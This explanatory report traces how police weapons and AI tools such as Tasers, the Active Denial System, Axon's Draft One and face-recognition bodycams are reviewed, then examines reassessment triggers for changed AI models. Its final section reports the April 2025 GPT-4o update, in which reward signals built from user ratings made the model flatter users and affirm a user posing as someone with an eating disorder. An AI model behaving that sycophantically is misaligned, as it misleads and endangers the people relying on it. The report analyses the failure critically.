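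On 20 January 2026 the Home Office asked MILLWEC, the committee that had replaced SACMILL the month before, whether a change to the shape of the dart's barb was significant. The committee counted a change as significant if it would alter how police used the weapon, including by raising the risk of harm or requiring different training or medical care. Seventeen days later, Deakin (2026) answered in *MILLWEC barb change recommendations letter* that it was not. The members thought that the new shape probably kept the dart deeper in the skin but did not make it go in deeper on impact. This is plausible, but Deakin acknowledges that they had little operational data to check it against.

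Neither SACMILL nor its predecessor could refuse a weapon. SACMILL states that it "neither endorses nor approves" what it reviews, and ministers make the decision. They have authorised all five Taser models listed in SACMILL's statement. The weapons may have deserved approval, or ministers may rarely refuse equipment the police want. The process is also fairly closed. The government did not publish the names of SACMILL's ordinary members, citing security. Oliver Feeley-Sprague of Amnesty International UK, who sat on a group that advises police chiefs on Tasers, complained that the group's members could not see the TASER 10 evidence before the approval. Jones promised to publish the reports.

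### Canada: an inquiry after a death

British Columbia reviewed the Taser only after a death. In October 2007, Robert Dziekański, a Polish immigrant, died at Vancouver's airport after officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) shocked him five times with one. The province appointed Thomas Braidwood, a retired appeal judge, to examine the weapon and then the death. His report on the weapon came out in 2009.

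Witnesses at Braidwood's inquiry included the former provincial minister who had allowed Tasers. Braidwood later told legislators that the minister was "appalled" at how little accurate scientific information he had received, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Minutes and Hansard* (2012). CTV News' *Tasers can cause death, says Braidwood* reports that the inquiry found Tasers could kill and that the risk rose with shocks to the chest or repeated shocks. The inquiry also found that the province had left each department to set its own rules. Police training came from the manufacturer's material, which had given officers the false impression that the weapon was always safe.

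Braidwood thought society was better off with the weapon, so he did not recommend a ban. His main proposal was to raise the threshold for using a Taser, so that an officer could use one only if someone was causing bodily harm or was about to, and only after considering de-escalation and lesser force. He also wanted shocks normally limited to five seconds each, defibrillators within reach, regular independent testing of every Taser, and a report on every use.

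A commissioner can only recommend, but the province accepted all of Braidwood's proposals while he was still presenting them. The RCMP, which policed about 70% of British Columbia under federal control, declined to follow the province's order until it had studied the report, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *BC judge rules Tasers can kill*. TASER International asked a court to overturn the findings and lost. In 2011 the province issued binding standards and announced that the RCMP had agreed to meet or exceed them (B.C. government, 2011).

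Police in the province discharged Tasers in 87% fewer incidents in 2011 than in 2007. No American policy change described so far was followed by nearly as large a drop. The whole drop cannot be attributed to the inquiry, because Dziekański's death, which a bystander filmed, may have made officers more cautious before there were any new rules. Braidwood said he understood that police had not used their guns more often, but he did not know whether more officers had been hurt, and he called for research.

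Some of the fall has probably been reversed. BC Policing and Security Branch's *BC Police Intermediate Weapon Use, 2024* records 396 discharges in 2024. If that were still 87% below the level of 2007, police would have discharged Tasers about 3,000 times in 2007. That is hard to believe, since it would have been more than one discharge for every Taser the province owned in 2020. (The two sets of figures may also count incidents slightly differently.)

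The rules may still be restraining officers. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of Tasers in British Columbia rose by 74%, from 2,993 to 5,195, and the number of officers certified to use them more than doubled, but discharges rose by only 15%. However, the share of discharges in which an officer pressed the weapon against the person's body doubled from 14% to 28%. In most of the 2024 cases the officer had also fired darts, so the contact may have been meant to complete the circuit rather than to cause pain.

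These records include a count of Taser discharges, which the United States lacks. Police discharged Tasers about 1,930 times over the five years, and one person died around the time of a shock. That is too few discharges to measure a rare danger. With one death instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, so the record is consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 400.

### The heat beam that passed its tests

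The US military examined the Active Denial System far more thoroughly than anyone examined the early Tasers, and then hardly used it. This less-lethal weapon is a truck-mounted transmitter that heats the skin with a beam of 95-gigahertz radio waves. The waves penetrate less than half a millimetre, deep enough to reach the nerves that sense heat. People in the beam feel as if they are burning and usually move out of it within seconds.

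Researchers exposed volunteers to the beam more than 10,000 times. Injuries that needed treatment were very rare, although an airman suffered second-degree burns in an accident during a 2007 test. A panel of outside scientists and doctors reviewed the research the following year and judged the risk of significant injury to be low. The weapon also went through the legal review that the Defense Department requires for new weapons. Neither review prevented its use. As with early Taser research, the evidence came from healthy volunteers. They could step out of the beam, which someone trapped in a dense crowd might not be able to do.

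In 2010 the military sent the weapon to Afghanistan and brought it home within weeks without using it on anyone. It was large and expensive, it took a long time to start from cold, and rain or dust could weaken the beam. The Taliban could also have used a secretive-sounding "pain ray" in their propaganda. The military never fully explained the withdrawal publicly, so it is uncertain how much each of these problems contributed, but a failed safety review was not one of the reasons.

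The Active Denial System, a heat beam, suggests that a government can test a weapon on people at length before using it. It is poor evidence that review stops weapons, because it had none of the advantages that helped the Taser spread quickly without such testing. The Taser was cheap, fitted on a belt and solved a problem that patrol officers had every day.

### California: councils that can say no

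Under Assembly Bill 481, a California law passed in 2021, a police department needs approval from its city council or county board before it acquires or uses military-type equipment. The council or board can therefore refuse the equipment, a power that Britain's medical advisers lack. The department must publish a policy covering the equipment's purpose, its cost and when officers may use it. The elected body votes in public, and may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would protect officers and civilians as well and that the policy safeguards people's rights.

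The law also covers equipment that departments already owned. Each year the department must report on how it used the equipment, and the elected body must decide whether to renew its approval. An annual vote is a sensible way to address capability creep because it does not depend on anyone noticing that a product has changed.

The law requires review only for equipment on a list, which includes remote-controlled ground vehicles, drones, armoured vehicles, the LRAD and microwave weapons, but not the ordinary handheld Taser. It would have required a vote on a robot like the one in Dallas, but not on any Taser model from the M26 to the TASER 10, unless local officials had chosen to add it to the list. The law also doesn't require independent tests. A council can demand evidence, but it may have little to go on except the department's own description.

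In 2022 the law led two cities to discuss whether police could use armed robots against people, a question police might otherwise have settled privately. Oakland's police were drafting their policy with members of the city's civilian police commission. Their bomb-disposal robots could carry a device that destroys suspicious packages with a blast from a shotgun cartridge, and the police wanted to keep the option of loading it with live ammunition and using it against a person in an emergency. After The Intercept reported the discussions in October, the department said it no longer wanted to pursue the idea.

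Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the city's draft policy that barred police from using robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with one that allowed them to kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other kind of force would do. They said they had no plans to fit robots with guns, but might send one in with explosives, as Dallas police had done. On 29 November the supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, after adding a requirement that one of a few senior officers authorise any such use.

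The vote drew protests and national attention. The policy needed a second vote, which is usually a formality. On 6 December the supervisors instead prohibited lethal robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

The supervisors had no new evidence about robots in December, but they had learned how unpopular their decision was. That is a legitimate reason for elected politicians to change their minds, and the public could object in time only because the law required a vote. Public objection is still an unreliable way to examine equipment, because reporters will cover a killer robot but probably not a new launcher for beanbag rounds on page 40 of a policy.

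Critics of the law say that most councils routinely approve what the police request, under policies too vague to rule much out. San Francisco's first text on robots added little, for example, because it repeated the existing condition that police may generally use deadly force only against a serious and immediate threat. A high approval rate is weaker evidence for their claim, because some departments may drop requests they expect to lose. Oakland's police gave up their armed robot before the council voted, so it would not appear in a count of refusals. A count of how often councils reduce an order, tighten a policy or decline to renew one would be more informative.

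### What waiting costs

The main objection to all this is that review delays tools that could save lives. Britain's record gives some idea of the possible delay.

| Taser model | Launched | Authorised in Britain | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M26 | 1999 | 2003 | 4 years |
| X26 | 2003 | 2005 | 2 years |
| X2 | 2011 | 2017 | 6 years |
| TASER 7 | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years |
| TASER 10 | January 2023 | October 2025 | Nearly 3 years |

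Review does not fully explain each gap. The medical committee gave its opinion on the X2 in 2016, when most of that six-year gap had already passed, perhaps because nobody had asked it sooner. But the X2 is also the best example of the harm delay can do. It delivered a lower charge than the X26, yet British police were still carrying the older and probably more dangerous X26 in 2017. When the X2 was approved, the Police Federation of England and Wales' *Taser approval good news, but funding needed* described the X26 as increasingly obsolete, with spare parts hard to find.

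Strict rules on use may also cause harm. After Braidwood's report, specialists in police use of force warned that his limits would needlessly increase deaths and serious injuries among officers and the public, according to Police1 (2009). An officer who has to wait until someone is about to cause harm may wait too long. If police in British Columbia did not shoot more people, as Braidwood understood, that is evidence against the warning, but it does not show whether injuries increased.

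The harm done by waiting depends mostly on what police have in the meantime. Officers without Tasers may have to shoot someone whom an M26 would have stopped, while officers who already carry the TASER 7 miss only whatever improvement the TASER 10 offers. The case for speed is therefore strongest for the first version of a tool, which is also the version people know least about. Britain dealt with this by letting some forces use the M26 in a trial while studies continued. Those forces got the weapon sooner than if they had waited for a full examination, and the government could still have withdrawn it before most officers had one.

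## AI software added to police equipment

Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, also tested Draft One in 2024 before most of their officers had it. The software, made by the Taser's maker, Axon, writes the first draft of a police report. Techdirt reports that it saved no time and that the department stopped using it that year. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan police departments using such software.

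Axon can sell AI to police easily because it already supplies their equipment. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the company has contracts with 17,000 law enforcement agencies. Its "AI Era" plan, a bundle of AI tools, brought in about $750 million in orders in 2025, about 10% of the company's total orders.

### From body camera to police report

Draft One starts with the audio from an officer's body camera, which software transcribes. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. Draft One then sends the transcript and Axon's instructions to an OpenAI language model, which writes the narrative. The model was GPT-4 when *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) studied the tool in Manchester. According to an Axon product card, one draft can combine recordings from several officers.

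The software does not use the video. If a man reached for his waistband, the draft would not mention it unless someone had said so aloud. The draft therefore contains bracketed gaps, which the officer must fill in or delete. The officer must also correct mistakes and sign a statement that the report matches their own recollection. Police Magazine reports that Draft One handles only minor incidents and charges by default. Axon says the software can also insert deliberate errors to check that officers are reading the drafts. EFF, a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, found that a bug had let officers get around these safeguards on at least three occasions.

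The officer then pastes the text into the department's records system and closes the window, which erases the AI's draft. Axon's Tasers log every trigger pull, but an Axon product manager told police that the drafts are erased deliberately, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes Axon's public defence that police have never had to keep anything except the final report. That is true of an officer's own rough drafts, but here a company's product writes the first draft, and a defence lawyer may reasonably want to know which sentences the officer wrote.

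Draft One's logs record that an officer asked for a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. Some departments cannot list the reports written with it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no disclosure in their reports that the software had been used, and could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, does include a disclosure, and staff who searched for it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Without a list, nobody can work out how often the software makes mistakes, just as nobody can calculate a death rate for Tasers without counting their uses.

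### Does it save time?

Axon advertises Draft One with a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that the software cut report-writing time by 82%. Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led the Manchester study, called the figure "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. According to KQED, the department also gave averages of 23 minutes without the software and 8 minutes with it, a cut of 65%.

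In Manchester, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They used the department's records system to measure the time between opening and submitting 755 reports, and found no significant difference between the groups. The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes a report, but a few extremely long times gave it a margin of error of 78 minutes in either direction, making it too imprecise to be informative on its own. When the researchers left out the longest 5% of reports, those written with Draft One took about 3 minutes longer, give or take 7, than the 47-minute average without it. Another analysis, which kept all the reports but gave less weight to the extreme ones, was consistent with anything from a 20% saving to a 20% increase. The trial therefore rules out a saving of 82% in Manchester, but not a modest one.

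The narrative is only part of a police report. Officers must also enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of evidence, and many already use templates for common offences. Checking the draft also takes time, which police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave as a reason for their own disappointing results, according to EFF. They did not keep the software after a three-month trial.

A different tool did worse in Hertfordshire, England, where police used it to turn interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. It added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to figures the ACLU quotes. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the statements were less readable than those written by officers, and that evaluators found "hallucinations", or invented details. Hertfordshire's police have stopped using their AI transcription tool,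 according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026).

Axon told Proof News that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes a report. That figure comes from agencies' experience, which can mislead. Many Manchester officers felt that the software made them faster when it had not. Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant there who co-wrote the study, thinks the work felt quicker because it took less thought. Making a tedious job less tiring is a real benefit, but it is different from the time savings Axon advertises.

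### Accuracy, and who notices mistakes

Adams also led a test of report quality, using reports from a randomised trial. Ninety-two police supervisors, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports, rated 80 reports, 20 of which involved AI, without knowing which ones did. They rated the AI reports no worse overall but significantly less accurate, a difference equivalent to a fall from the 50th to the 36th percentile.

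The finding on accuracy, one of six qualities the researchers tested, is not very secure. If the software had no effect and the six ratings were independent, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one rating would differ as much as accuracy did. Luck is a less likely explanation because the AI reports scored lower on all six, but a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. Supervisors' ratings are also a poor substitute for checking each report against the video.

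A firmer result is that supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports involved AI. They rated the AI reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that cannot see, but approved about 22% of them, the same share as of the other reports. This is a problem for departments that rely on sergeants to catch the software's mistakes.

Believable mistakes in AI-written police reports are more dangerous than obvious ones because they are harder to catch. In Heber City, Utah, AI software generated a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The sergeant who explained the error still said the technology saved him six to eight hours a week. An error in King County, Washington, was more plausible, and a reader who had not been at the scene would have had no reason to doubt it. Criminal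 Legal News describes a memo in which prosecutors there cited a Draft One report that placed an officer at a scene he had not attended.

An officer who attended the incident may not be a reliable check on an AI-generated report either. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. According to the team's conference paper, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in such a report can distort what people remember, and actively reviewing the report protects them only partly. Officers who attended an incident may remember it better than people who read about it. But if the draft has changed an officer's memory,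 a signature confirming that the report matches that memory is weaker evidence that the report is accurate.

### Face recognition returns

In 2019 Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on police cameras, and the company did not add it. In December 2025 Axon began testing it on officers' cameras in Edmonton, Canada. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, says the software compared faces with those of 6,341 people whom police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and 724 people wanted on serious warrants.

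About 50 officers took part in the trial, which ran only in daylight. They received no alerts, and trained staff reviewed possible matches later. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. Axon acknowledges that distance, lighting and angle still affect it, and can make it less accurate for people with darker skin. Barry Friedman, who used to chair the board, wants the company to publish its evidence. He supports pilots in principle, but said neither police agencies nor vendors should make this decision alone.

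Edmonton's police commission, which oversees the force, considered the plan for a facial recognition bodycam trial in September 2025 and did not object, because it was only a test, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. The police said they had to submit the assessment but did not need her approval. McLeod disagreed, telling the CBC that there is "no exception in the act for pilots", Biometric Update reports.

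A fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to continue the trial into January. The commission expected a report before any further step, but as of April 2026 the police had not published one. Kate Robertson of Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

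### New features on old contracts

| Software | How police got it | Vote by elected officials | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI package in Rialto, California | New nine-year contract for $14.3 million | Council approved it unanimously | None reported |
| AI tools in Kennewick, Washington | Contract renewal at about the same price | None reported | None reported |
| Translation in Winnipeg, Canada | Addition to a free camera trial | None reported | None reported |
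| Draft One in Manchester | Trial before full adoption | None reported | Randomised trial of time saved |
| Face recognition in Edmonton | Trial on about 50 officers' cameras | None reported | None reported |

Rialto's single vote covered report writing, live translation, AI searches of surveillance cameras, and drones. In Pima County, Arizona, the sheriff's deputies' union helped defeat a $45 million contract, partly because it feared the contract would leave less money for officers. Neither decision depended on whether the software was accurate.

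Kennewick's police were renewing their contract for cameras and Tasers when Axon added more AI tools to its range. The price was about the same with or without AI, so they had no financial reason to refuse it. They have left the new features off while they decide questions such as whether AI may write arrest reports.

In June 2026, 40 Winnipeg police officers began a free six-month trial of Axon body cameras, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Winnipeg police to launch body camera program next week* (2026). Eleven weeks later, the police added software that translates more than 50 languages, Winnipeg Free Press' *AI translator coming to Winnipeg police body cams* (2026) reports. Translation could help people who speak little English, but a mistranslated answer could make someone look guilty.

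Axon now sells cameras partly on features they will gain later. On 24 October 2026 it announced the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier cameras. Axon (2026) says that the Pro version will gain new AI abilities as they become available. It also announced Escalation Detection, which looks for signs of conflict while a camera is recording and alerts someone who can watch the live video and send help. Escalation Detection will also run on the older Body 4, although Axon has not said when. A city that bought the Body 4 to record its officers could then have a camera that flags encounters that seem to be turning violent. Axon had to send out a new power pack when it strengthened the Taser X26 in its first year, but it can add a camera feature through software alone.

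### How information affects force

These products record what happened, identify people or send alerts. None of them can shock, spray or strike anyone, and a person decides what to do. But what officers believe about someone affects how much force they use.

Face recognition errors could lead police to treat harmless people as dangerous. Edmonton's lists cover about 0.7% of a city of roughly a million people. Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 residents, 70 of whom are on a list, and the software recognises 90% of those 70 but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would produce 63 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about three in five would be about the wrong person. (These error rates are illustrative, and police probably meet people on the lists more often than chance would suggest.) Human reviewers should catch many of the errors, but an officer in the street may have only seconds. An officer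 told that a harmless stranger is "armed and dangerous" could draw a weapon. The Edmonton trial sent no alerts, so it could not test how officers would react.

Better information can also keep police from using force, as it did in Chula Vista when a drone operator saw that a man's "gun" was a cigarette lighter. Escalation Detection might bring a calmer colleague to a tense encounter, or just more armed officers.

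Report-writing software can affect what happens after an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) explains that police reports are often the only official record of an incident and that they influence charges, detention and plea bargains. They can also influence whether a court finds that an officer's force was reasonable. Manchester's training encouraged officers to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, because this improves the draft. But an officer who shouts "stop resisting" puts a claim of resistance in the transcript, even if the person is not resisting. The video may show that the claim is wrong, but someone has to watch it to find the error.

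### The rules so far

Utah and California have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclosure that AI was used and requires the report's author to certify that they have checked it. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a disclosure on every page and requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. EFF concluded in July 2025, when SB 524 was still a bill, that Draft One could not comply because it saved no drafts. California police can therefore use it lawfully only if it now works differently. With saved drafts, researchers could finally measure what officers change. But neither law requires anyone to test the software's accuracy before police use it. California's law on military-type equipment also does not list report-writing software among the items that need a council vote.

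King County's prosecutors went further without a new law by refusing any police narrative written with AI's help, though they hope to accept such reports once the technology improves (EFF). Their refusal may be more effective than a disclosure rule, because police have little use for a report that prosecutors will not accept.

Federal guidance is stricter about testing but does not cover local police. In April 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies how to handle "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. They can obtain waivers, and limited pilots that meet certain conditions are exempt. ICE would have to consider these rules before putting face recognition on its officers'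 cameras. An agency could argue that the rules do not apply to software that drafts reports, because any decision is based on the report the officer signed.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. Other police uses, including face recognition on recorded video, count as "high-risk", though software that only drafts reports may not. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's standards before selling it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed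 delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", such as a change in its intended purpose or an unplanned change that affects whether it meets the rules. Adding face recognition to a camera sold for recording would probably qualify, but a series of small accuracy updates might not, particularly if the maker had described them in its first assessment.

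## General-purpose AI models and the argument from small steps

Axon's report-writing software relied on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not built for police work. Such models can also write computer code, translate, and answer medical or legal questions. EU law calls them general-purpose AI models because each can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Their developers change them often, and present many of the changes as point releases that improve an existing model rather than as new models.

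The history of police equipment suggests an argument that such models could become dangerous without proper scrutiny. It has five premises:

1. Officials examine a product only when it falls into a category or crosses a threshold.
2. A model can become more capable without doing either.
3. Developers produce most of the evidence about their own models.
4. The harms are spread across many people, and nobody counts them well.
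5. People use the models for purposes that nobody tested.

If all five are true, a model could gain abilities and become part of people's lives without a review by any outsider with the power to stop it. The first two matter most, because if every important change led to an outside review, the reviewers could check the developer's evidence and ask about harms and new uses.

### Compute as a threshold

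The main legal threshold for AI models is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies above 10^26 operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

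Compute is a much better test than the Taser's propellant, because a model trained with more compute is usually more capable, whereas the propellant is no guide to the strength of the shock. The Commission still calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. California's officials have less freedom. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, a state department will recommend changes every year from January 2027.

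Both laws add up the compute from successive rounds of training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold, and later adds three rounds of 1 × 10^25 each. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies even though none of the added rounds is large.

However, compute does not capture other kinds of improvement. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that better prompts, access to tools and software that coordinates several copies of a model can improve performance without changing the model itself. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which developers the law should cover than for deciding when a model it already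 covers needs another examination.

### When a changed model counts as new

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that there is no objective point at which a changed model becomes a new one. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners replace every plank.

Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changes it. A model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, leaves it legally the same model. A developer could therefore improve a model for years without legally making a new one. But if the model poses systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing it for as long as it exists. Because every version counts as the same model, that duty continues through each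 change.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently do. Smaller modifications can still matter, and Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of further training that makes a model highly knowledgeable about chemical or biological weapons.

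*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out more detailed rules, which developers can sign up to as a way of complying with the law. Signatories run light evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify, based for example on time, compute or the tools a model can use. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes such trigger points in its template for a company's safety policy.

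Signatories must also carry out a full risk assessment before they first release a model, and again if a change materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools or more computing time for each answer can undermine that case. If a signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. This is a sensible protection against small steps because the report is due even if no single step is large. But models can improve a lot in six months. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measured the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks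 take a skilled person. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. The faster rate has since proved the better predictor. At that rate, the length grows 2.8-fold in six months.

The Code relaxes its requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, but the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. These increases could add up if a developer used each release as the reference for the next. The Code limits this danger by requiring that any reference model released since the Code's publication has gone through the full assessment.

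From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could enforce the law by fining developers, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It could also demand access to models or order recalls from that date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model (one above the 10^26 threshold) or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties are in force, according to National Law Review. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has argued for a legal rule of this kind, under which the largest developers would update their published safety documents whenever they substantially modified a model. But SB 53 does not define "substantially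 modified". Each large developer must explain in a published framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so a developer that counts few changes as substantial could comply with the law while reporting very little.

The US government's 2026 framework for examining models before release is formally voluntary, so a developer has no clear legal duty to submit a point release it considers too minor.

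### The companies' own triggers

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had an unusually clear rule for when to repeat a comprehensive assessment. The company compared each model with the last one it had assessed this way. It did another assessment if effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms, had risen fourfold, or if six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. The time limit covered improvements that the company could not measure well.

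Under version 3 of the policy, introduced in 2026, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its AI systems as a whole. It also publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's tests and risks. A report on all its systems could catch gradual change better than a test of each release. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and describes its fundamental design principle as flexibility. Because Anthropic writes the policy, it can also change the policy's triggers.

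Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in further training. The September 2025 framework instead requires another risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This standard is more relevant to risk than a compute figure, but harder for outsiders to check.

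OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include incremental updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, but someone has to test an update to discover that it is.

These rules weaken the argument from small steps. American law never required a new safety test when a Taser's charge increased, but several laws and policies now require one when an AI model changes materially. The remaining weakness is that developers usually decide which changes are material, and they have commercial reasons to release quickly.

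### Four releases that add up

A trigger's effect depends heavily on which version the developer compares the new one with. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose scoring a model on several abilities before and after a change, then adding up the size of each difference, whether the score rose or fell. If one score rises by 3 points, another by 1 and a third by 2, the total change is 6.

Suppose that a change of more than 10 points in a model's score requires a full outside examination, and that outsiders have examined version 1.0. The developer then makes four minor releases. The scores are invented.

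| Version | Coding | Biology | Planning | Change from previous version | Change from last examined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | – | – |
| 1.1 | 43 | 31 | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 45 | 33 | 25 | 7 | 13, so examined |
| 1.3 | 48 | 34 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 50 | 37 | 29 | 7 | 13, so examined |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, no release triggers an examination, even though version 1.4 is 26 points away from the only version that outsiders examined. If it compares each version with the last one examined, the same threshold triggers two examinations. Anthropic's earlier policy used the second method.

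Whether a rule is triggered also depends on how change is measured. A rule based only on the largest change in any one ability would not be triggered even when comparing 1.4 with 1.0, since no score has risen by more than 10. Adding up the changes between successive versions can also mislead. If the coding score rises by four points in one release and falls by four in the next, the changes total eight, but the score is back where it started. It is therefore better to compare the new version directly with the last one examined.

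Even this rule treats a point gained in biology like a point gained in coding, although an improvement in biology might be much more dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. If it is too low, examiners will spend their time on trivial updates. The researchers also note that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, which a capability score would not show.

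### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI made a change of this kind by accident. It updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT gave several, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

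OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier. For each update, staff typically test many small adjustments separately, combine them in a single model and evaluate the result. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

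Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI did test the combined model before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. This was a poor choice of evidence, because people tend to like being flattered, and the users' approval was partly a result of the sycophancy.

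OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company first said, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison called that explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's longer one, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

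OpenAI then said one lesson was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

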